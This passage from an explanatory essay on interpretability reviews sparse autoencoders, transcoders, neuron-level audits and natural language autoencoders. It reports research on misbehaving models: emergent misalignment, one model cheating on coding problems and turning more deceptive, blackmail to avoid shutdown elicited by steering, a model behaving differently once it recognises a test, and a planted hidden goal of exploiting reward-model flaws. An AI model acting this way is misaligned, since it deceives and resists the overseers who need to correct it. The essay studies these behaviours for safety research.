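Real transcoders also respond differently from the MLPs they imitate. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and an MLP in the language model Gemma 3 4B. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match, and nearly all of it came from latents that each closely copied a single MLP neuron. The remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05. Superposition may account for part of the mismatch, but 0.05 is very low. However, Jacobians describe only responses to small changes,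 and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the two respond alike to larger interventions.

Ameisen and colleagues compared larger changes by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first latent. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which latents affect each other, but longer chains of steps need more checking.

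### Pushing the model outside its normal range

An intervention can produce the predicted answer through a path that the model never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed an example. A tiny network assigns activations of four numbers to class A or class B. It has three internal units and chooses A if their sum is above zero:

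u₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

A researcher who wants to find the direction for "A" subtracts the average B activation from the average A activation. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which the researcher adds to each B activation:

| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
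| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Altered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Altered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The network classifies both altered activations as A, as predicted. But it classifies one of them that way only because of u₃, which is inactive for every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the classifications would think the experiment had confirmed how the network recognises A.

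Grant and colleagues also found that common interventions on real models, including replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction, move activations away from their natural distribution. This shift may be harmless if later layers ignore it, but it may also have effects that appear only in other contexts. They therefore recommend reporting how far the altered activations are from the natural distribution and repeating the experiment in different contexts.

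Experiments like the Dallas one risk producing their effects through an accidental path because they use strong interventions. Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some latents by up to 15. Ameisen and colleagues call their own choice of strengths "somewhat ad hoc", and they often activated inserted latents well above their typical level. In the Dallas experiment, inserting something other than a US state required a stronger intervention. An accidental path is unlikely to produce an answer as specific as "Sacramento", but it could easily produce a vaguer effect, such as fewer refusals.

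Researchers can also try to keep the altered activations close to those the model normally produces. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, the straight line between two opposite days passes through the centre, which represents no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along such straight lines with steering along the curved surface on which the natural activations lie. To steer along the surface, researchers must first work out its shape.

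### What stays in the error

One likely reason for the large doses is that the latents capture only part of what the model represents. Suppose an activation represents "Texas" with a strength of 10, of which the latents capture 7 and the reconstruction error holds 3. Setting the latents to zero leaves a strength of 3, which may be enough for the model to answer "Austin". A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model does not use "Texas". Removing "Texas" completely would require setting the latents to −3, or about −0.43 times their original strength. In practice nobody knows how much is in the error, so it is easy to choose a dose that is too small or too large.

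Researchers usually leave the error unchanged, so the altered activation combines the latents for California with an error from a prompt about Texas. The subject-verb experiment showed that errors can carry information that the model's output depends on. A useful check would be to swap only the errors between the Dallas and Oakland prompts. If the answer to the Dallas prompt moved towards "Sacramento", the latents would not be the whole explanation.

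### Several hypotheses that predict the same effect

Even a perfect experimental result may fit more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that two incompatible algorithms each predicted the effect of every intervention on a tiny network's internal states, and each did so at several locations in the network.

In the Dallas experiment, the inserted latents might represent Sacramento rather than California, since the researchers found them on a prompt about California's capital. Either way, the model would answer "Sacramento". To test which explanation is right, researchers could insert the same latents into a prompt that asks for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. Latents for California should produce "Los Angeles", while latents for Sacramento should still produce "Sacramento".

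Rival explanations are harder to exclude when the claim is about something like a belief. Šekrst and Geld discuss experiments with the newer method that describes activations in English. Its descriptions indicated that a model believed it was being tested, and they changed as expected when researchers steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. But a state that merely tracked artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would have responded the same way. No single intervention can exclude every rival explanation, so researchers have to say which ones they tested.

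### Latents that describe but do not steer

Two latents that look almost identical can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an example in which a prompt asks for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active latents both fired on the word "green" in similar passages and directly promoted green-related words. Inhibiting one of them changed the answer from "green" to "red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

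The researchers explained the difference by looking at which latents each one influences in later layers. The ineffective latent was connected to latents for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on web pages. Inhibiting it did affect the answer to a different kind of question. When they asked for the hex value of green, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

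To test whether such differences are predictable, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to work. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right latent first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Score |
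|---|---|
| Passages on which it fires most strongly | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later latents it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking was barely better than chance when it used only the passages, which are the usual basis for a label. Knowing the later latents helped but did not come close to solving the problem. Ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also deliberately chose latents that were hard to tell apart, so labels are probably a better guide in general than these scores suggest.

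But an auditor may well face such look-alikes. Anthropic tested several latents related to desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one of the latents made the model choose blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. Only that latent had later connections that suggested acting on desperation and not just discussing it. The experiment shows that the latent can cause blackmail when researchers strengthen it artificially, but not whether it would ever become that active in ordinary use.

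A failure to steer is also ambiguous, because inhibiting one latent may have no effect if others do the same job. Successful steering does not prove that a latent's direction is correct either, since SAEs with almost frozen decoders could edit facts nearly as well as fully trained ones.

### What a convincing intervention study includes

Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy:

- **Random-direction controls.** The researchers repeat the experiment with random directions, and with unrelated latents, at the same strength. If these change the answer as often, the original effect may be mere damage. The random directions should vary in the same way as real activations, or they will be too harmless to serve as a fair comparison.
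- **Dose response.** The researchers increase the strength in small steps. The effect should grow steadily and begin within the range that the latent normally reaches. If it appears only at 15 times the usual strength, it says little about how the model normally works.
- **A test of necessity.** Removing the latents should remove the behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for addition in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the contributions of a few latents that copied known arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. The remaining 30.6% suggests that the model has other routes to the answer.
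- **A test of sufficiency.** Adding the latents where they were inactive should produce the behaviour, as "California" did in the Dallas prompt.
- **A test against a named rival.** The study should include at least one experiment for which the leading alternative predicts a different result.
- **Predictions fixed beforehand.** The researchers write down the expected output, the layer and the strength before they run the experiment.

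An example from Ameisen and colleagues shows why it matters to fix predictions beforehand. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 to 36 + 59, but when they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, it answered 98. That seems to fit an explanation in which the model used the remaining 9 twice, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such patterns.

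Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups of latents before measuring the effects, so they could not relabel a latent to fit the result, but they did not formally register their hypotheses. Hanna and Ameisen's study of whether models plan rhymes was stricter. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) says they organised it around two conditions that could have failed: the latents had to predict the rhyming word before the model wrote it, and they had to causally affect that word.

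The choice of layer and strength also needs fixing. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Suppose that a false hypothesis has a 10% chance of passing at any one setting. If a researcher tries nine settings and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61

In the earlier example, a single positive result raised confidence from 66% to 94%. A positive result from the best of nine settings would raise it from 66% to only about 76%, even if a true hypothesis were certain to pass. This figure assumes that the settings are independent, which real ones are not, so the actual loss of confidence would probably be smaller. Researchers can avoid most of that loss by choosing the layer and strength on one prompt, such as the one about Dallas, and then testing other cities with the same layer and strength.

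## Have explanations from autoencoders held up in use?

Practical use provides broader evidence than interventions, which test one explanation at a time, often one that researchers picked because it looked promising. If an SAE captures what the target model represents, it should help people with tasks whose outcome they can check, such as finding a fault in a model or detecting harmful requests. The results mostly fit the pattern that Peng and colleagues described, in which SAEs succeed on open questions but lose to other methods on known concepts.

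### Finding a planted goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which they fine-tuned a language model to give it a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, lists extracting a hidden goal among the things sparse autoencoders have proved useful for.

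The game suits SAEs well. The auditors had no examples of the goal, so they could not begin by training a probe for it, and their answer could be checked against a known one. But an SAE may not have been necessary. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline in the game. His main conclusion was that people can more easily understand training data without interpretability than he had thought. An auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data cannot use that baseline, so an SAE could still be useful.

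A single game cannot show how often a method fails, because even a method that finds only 20% of hidden goals could succeed once. To be 95% confident that a method finds at least 90% of such goals, auditors would need 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. They would also need games with unmodified models, to learn how often people who read an SAE's labels report a hidden goal that isn't there.

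### Persona latents

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

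They used an SAE to look for the cause, in four steps:

1. **Train the SAE.** It had 2.1 million latents and was trained on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from before the fine-tuning.
2. **Compare the models.** They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity had risen most.
3. **Steer.** They added each latent's decoder direction to the original model's activations to see whether it became misaligned. They limited the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent.
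4. **Interpret.** They kept the ten latents with the strongest effect and read the passages on which these fired.

The most effective latent fired on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fired on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm.

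Some support for the label did not depend on the SAE, although it came from a different model. Wang and colleagues also rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for giving bad answers, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

The toxic persona latent also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones that the researchers examined. This may partly reflect how they found the latent, since they ranked latents by activity in nine of the misaligned models. The result for a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems is harder to explain that way. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the latent was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

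Results were more ambiguous when the training data mixed good and bad examples. The latent became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data were bad, but misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues see the rise in activity as a possible early warning. It correctly indicated bad training data, but it could equally count as a false alarm about the model's behaviour, since the models with 5% bad data still scored 0% for misalignment.

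Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could detect it easily, and had prompts that produced it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so its effects were likely to stand out. To see how much depended on the prompts, they ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor could read 100 labels in an afternoon, but would have to recognise which ones mattered. Wang and colleagues also do not know how well the steering step would work without a known behaviour to measure.

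A different group has since found similar latents in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment fine-tuning. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while latents related to safety and to the assistant's identity became less active. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates. This is better evidence than a second SAE on GPT-4o would be, because both the models and the SAEs differ. However, an error common to all SAEs could still affect both groups' results.

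### Assessments before release

Developers also use SAEs to examine new models before releasing them. In a June 2026 update, Anthropic calls them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Its researchers usually start from a transcript in which the model did something worrying and look for latents that were active. They then use those latents to monitor other transcripts or to build attribution graphs. For the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, they compared contrasting prompts to isolate groups of relevant latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic also used the method that describes activations in English in that assessment.

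The June update also describes two practical problems. An SAE produces separate readings for every token, so even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of them, and many of the latents concern only syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn and training an SAE on the averages. With 64 active latents, a 500-token turn would give 64 readings instead of 32,000.

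In one example, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the averaged SAE's description of a turn 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% of the time with the ordinary one. These scores measure how well the latents describe a text to another language model, which does not show that they explain the assistant's behaviour.

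A method simpler than an SAE solved the main problem in testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment. The model scored 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that Anthropic's researchers took the difference between activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Nanda's team at DeepMind reports that SAEs did not beat this kind of steering.

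Release assessments are more realistic than the auditing game, but they are harder to score. Nobody planted a fault in Opus 4.6, so there is no known answer for checking which of the SAE's readings were right or what it missed.

### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison with other methods. They collected 113 data sets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe on activations from Gemma 2 9B. They also trained SAE probes, classifiers that use only the 16 or 128 latents that differ most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

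To make the comparison fair, they imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved performance on new data. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and average performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to do better in difficult conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents should be less able to fit accidental patterns. They tested the probes with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes, and with up to half the training labels flipped at random. SAE probes brought no consistent gain in any condition. They also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

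Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one data set. Its SAE probes used the strongest value of each latent anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried this on 60 data sets, the SAE seemed to improve a great deal, until they gave the baseline a good way to use all the tokens too:

| SAE probe | Competing baseline | Data sets on which the SAE won |
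|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Strongest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test in 2025 on detecting whether a user intends harm, which matters more for safety. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on other data sets with new jailbreaks. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents came close to perfect on the training distribution but transferred less well than the linear probe, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

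The SAEs did help the team debug the data by showing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which may have helped the linear probe as well, since it could no longer rely on them. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that one latent fired on many ungrammatical sentences that a standard grammar data set listed as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models later put the share of wrong labels at 25%. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression, presumably because the SAE had learned it without those labels. However, logistic regression had also flagged such sentences, so the problem could have been discovered without the SAE.

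These results come from SAEs made in 2024 for small open models. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka, and found that newer ones did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept and for steering a model towards it. It tested 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A language model wrote examples of each concept, and the methods that need training used 144 examples.

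The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

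| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
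| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Asking the model to include the concept steered it more than five times as well as the SAE did. Subtracting one average activation from another also did better than the SAE on both tasks.

The gap between the two SAE rows is the most worrying result for someone who reads SAE explanations. A latent chosen by its label detected the concept with a score of 0.695, while the best latent in the same dictionary scored 0.917. The dictionary usually contained a good detector, but choosing by label led to a different one. Wu and colleagues accept that automated labels explain at least part of the SAE's poor performance, because these labels tend to describe particular words and miss abstract concepts. Even the best latent's score is not impressive, because counting words did about as well.

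Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. When they selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs came close to LoRA's steering score on the same benchmark. That would be several times the original SAE score, though still below prompting. This result suggests that much of the failure lay in choosing and labelling the latents. But the procedure needs labelled examples, so it gives up the SAE's main advantage over a probe.

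### How much should a defeat count?

A probe is trained to find a concept chosen in advance, while an SAE is not, so an SAE's readings aren't necessarily false just because a probe detects harmful intent better. Similarly, the linear probe in AxBench was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, and its weaker steering doesn't mean it detected the wrong thing.

Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. A commenter on the DeepMind results suggested this may be because the target model's concept differs slightly from the benchmark's. Suppose the model represents something that agrees with people's idea of harmful intent in 98% of cases. A faithful latent would then be wrong on the other 2%, while a probe could combine many features to match the human definition. The commenter suggested that predicting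 the target model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, would be a better test of faithfulness.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that a narrow defeat would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concept. The disagreement is really about how likely a good SAE was to win. Suppose that someone is 50% confident in an SAE, and that a bad SAE would beat the probe 5% of the time. If a good one would win 80% of the time, a defeat lowers the confidence to

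0.2 / (0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.17

If a good one would win only 10% of the time, the confidence hardly changes:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.95) ≈ 0.49

These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Kantamneni and colleagues say the model's true features might give only a mild advantage in probing. They suggest repeating the test on board-game models, where researchers know some of the true features.

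Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why their SAE probe for the phrase "living room" failed on French text. Its best latent, automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms", had a detection score of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Another latent detected Italian subjects with a score of 0.989, but its label was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Such mismatches between a latent's label and its behavior would be faults in an explanation even if there were no probe to compare it with.

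Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing those they judge irrelevant. In earlier work, he and his colleagues did this with a classifier of people's biographies that relied on gender. They removed the latents related to gender, without needing labelled examples that isolated gender from everything else. This method depends on people reading the latents correctly, so its success is better evidence for the explanations than a good sparse probe. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had expected, and is less confident that the method will work on harder ones.

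The probing and steering comparisons scored classifiers and generated text. They did not measure whether an SAE explanation improves a person's judgement of a model. The auditing game comes closer, because people had to reach a conclusion about a model. A proper trial could give two groups of auditors the same time and access, but give only one group the SAE. Including models with nothing wrong would let the trial measure false alarms as well as missed faults.

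### The laboratories change their priorities

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs but gave them lower priority because of its 2025 results. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs in their current form were far from capturing a canonical set of true concepts inside a model, and that it was unclear whether such concepts exist. Besides the probing results, they cited other groups' findings that SAEs did poorly at steering and at removing dangerous knowledge from models. Most of the successes seemed to come from narrow or contrived tasks.

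In December 2025 the team announced a wider change, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on whichever safety problems it could make progress on. It still regards decomposing activations into useful components as "clearly an important problem", but wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering seems "far out of reach". The team now judges a method by its performance on tasks with measurable results, and regrets measuring its SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity for so long. In his talk, Nanda called SAEs "actually pretty great" for generating hypotheses, but said they do worse than steering vectors and linear probes on known concepts.

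Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's historical aim as understanding models fully "by decomposing them into interpretable components". The team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' cognition at other levels of abstraction.

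DeepMind's announcement is stronger evidence against SAEs than Lindsey's. DeepMind's team changed course partly because SAEs had failed at tasks it had set them. Lindsey's stated reasons concern what safety work now requires. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and several have misbehaved in ways that call for investigating what they were "thinking" at the time. Those are reasons to want better readings of a model's internal state, whether or not an SAE provides them.

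Giving up on a complete decomposition changes little for Marks, who had always treated SAEs as a kind of clustering loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. He acknowledges that people who hoped to list everything a model represents, and so rule out dangerous features, have more reason to change their minds.

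## Can the second model be avoided or replaced by a better one?

The objection to SAEs would matter much less if people could interpret the target model directly or had a better second model. Researchers have tried both, but each attempt leaves something different unexplained.

### Reading the model's own neurons

SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. The interpretability company Goodfire now disputes this. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audits counted each "pole" separately. About 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable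 in an older model, by its most generous measure.

Cammarata's explanation is that neurons pick up related uses during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. Poor tools also made neurons look less coherent than they were. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool analyzed only earlier words, but the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

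The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Neurons also respond more weakly to looser associations, such as other voyages and steam engines for the Titanic neuron. An auditor may also need finer distinctions than these. Someone who knows a neuron's history can see how the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" are related, but a person who sees the neuron fire still has to find out which of them it responded to.

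The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. In the earlier splicing illustration, a 2.9% rise from a loss of 2.0 would make the model only as good as one trained with about 31% of the compute. The weak activations may therefore together contribute a good deal to the model's performance.

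Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's effects on the model into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. Others were polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. With a neuron's description, a judge model could do three things:

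- tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy;
- predict the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage from removing it, as a share of the damage that was possible to undo;
- write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

A wrong description would probably fail the writing test. The test against random text is much easier, for the same reason that an overly broad SAE label can score well. Suppose that a neuron fires strongly in 1% of passages and the judge errs 5% of the time in either direction. When the judge predicts that the neuron will fire, the chance that it is right is only

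(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

Language models wrote and judged these descriptions, so the labelling still depends on an auxiliary network. But much of the original objection no longer applies, because the neurons belong to the target model. There is no reconstruction error, random seed or dictionary size to consider, and switching off a neuron intervenes on a part of the model itself.

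Some of the evidence for neurons does not depend on descriptions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In the Dallas task, small sets of neurons encoded steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes the verb-agreement circuits as comparable in sparsity and faithfulness to circuits made from SAE latents.

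Neuron descriptions leave out attention. They may also miss a concept that the model represents only as a pattern across many neurons, so the lack of a neuron for deception would not show that the model never represents deception.

The results may also depend on the texts used. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post gives no evidence that neurons would be harder to read on such texts. But a safety audit most needs reliable descriptions on these inputs, and good results on ordinary text would not show that the descriptions are reliable there.

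### Building models to be readable

Rudin's answer was to use a readable model in the first place. OpenAI tried a version of this for language models in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), forcing most of a model's weights to be zero during training so that each neuron had only a few connections. People could then trace the circuits for some simple tasks neuron by neuron. However, sparser models are less capable for their size, and keeping larger ones readable remains difficult.

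Mixture of Decoders (2025) makes individual layers sparse instead. It expands a layer into tens of thousands of specialised sublayers and uses only a few of them for each token. If researchers train the new layer to imitate an existing one and use it only for analysis, it is a substitute, like a transcoder. If they leave it in the model permanently, an explanation of the layer applies to the model people use. The tests used models with up to 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

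Readable designs are little help to someone who has to audit an existing model. Their parts also come unlabeled, so people or language models still have to work out what each neuron or sublayer does.

### Describing activations in English

Anthropic took the opposite approach with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the newer method that Šekrst and Geld criticise. An NLA replaces the SAE's list of latents with a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one in three steps:

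1. **Copy the target model twice.** One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
2. **Give both copies a start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Both copies learn from these guesses, after which the NLA typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.
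3. **Train them together.** The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation, and the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its initial style, because nothing else in the training requires readable English.

The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance, and their descriptions led to some findings that researchers could check. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, as if the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language.

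The researchers also used NLAs to intervene on Claude's activations. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description evidently captured something that affected the rhyme, although some of the new lines were incoherent.

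NLAs did better than SAEs in the auditing game with a planted goal. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited flaws in the system used to score its answers during training, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI agents that audited the target with an NLA but without its training data discovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The SAE had latents for individual quirks, such as the chocolate, but not for the motive behind them. SAEs had helped in an earlier version of the game, but only when researchers trained them on the data that had given the target its goal.

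By the same calculation as for attribution graphs, one unsuccessful run would lower a 50% suspicion only to about 46%. The result also depended on choosing the right layer, since NLAs trained on a later layer identified some of the quirks but never the motive.

The verbalizer's answer may also have come partly from its own weights. It started as a copy of the target model, so its weights contained what the target had learned about the scoring system, and a hint in the activation could have prompted it to recall the motive. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the model was thinking about that goal at a particular moment.

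### Identifying a state without describing it

An NLA's training rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor find the right activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is different from describing the activation truthfully. Suppose a description states that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words. If so, replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class might hardly change the reconstruction score. An intervention could distinguish the two claims, because they predict different effects on the model's answer.

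Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that the reconstructor rewards truth. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, and Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this if the reconstructor rewarded closeness to the text rather than truth. All the deleted claims were also about the text the model was reading, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was thinking.

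A more direct test is to start an NLA with bad guesses, as Zhang and Turner (2026) did with Qwen2.5-7B in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. The resulting NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as ordinary ones, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible, so good reconstruction does not require a plausible description. Even in NLAs that started with sensible guesses, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

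In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced individual claims in a public NLA's descriptions with false alternatives. Reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of the specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because when a topic was known to be present, the test detected it only 28% of the time. If the test missed specific claims as often, the share would still be only about 7%. The NLA seems to rebuild activations mainly from the gist of its descriptions.

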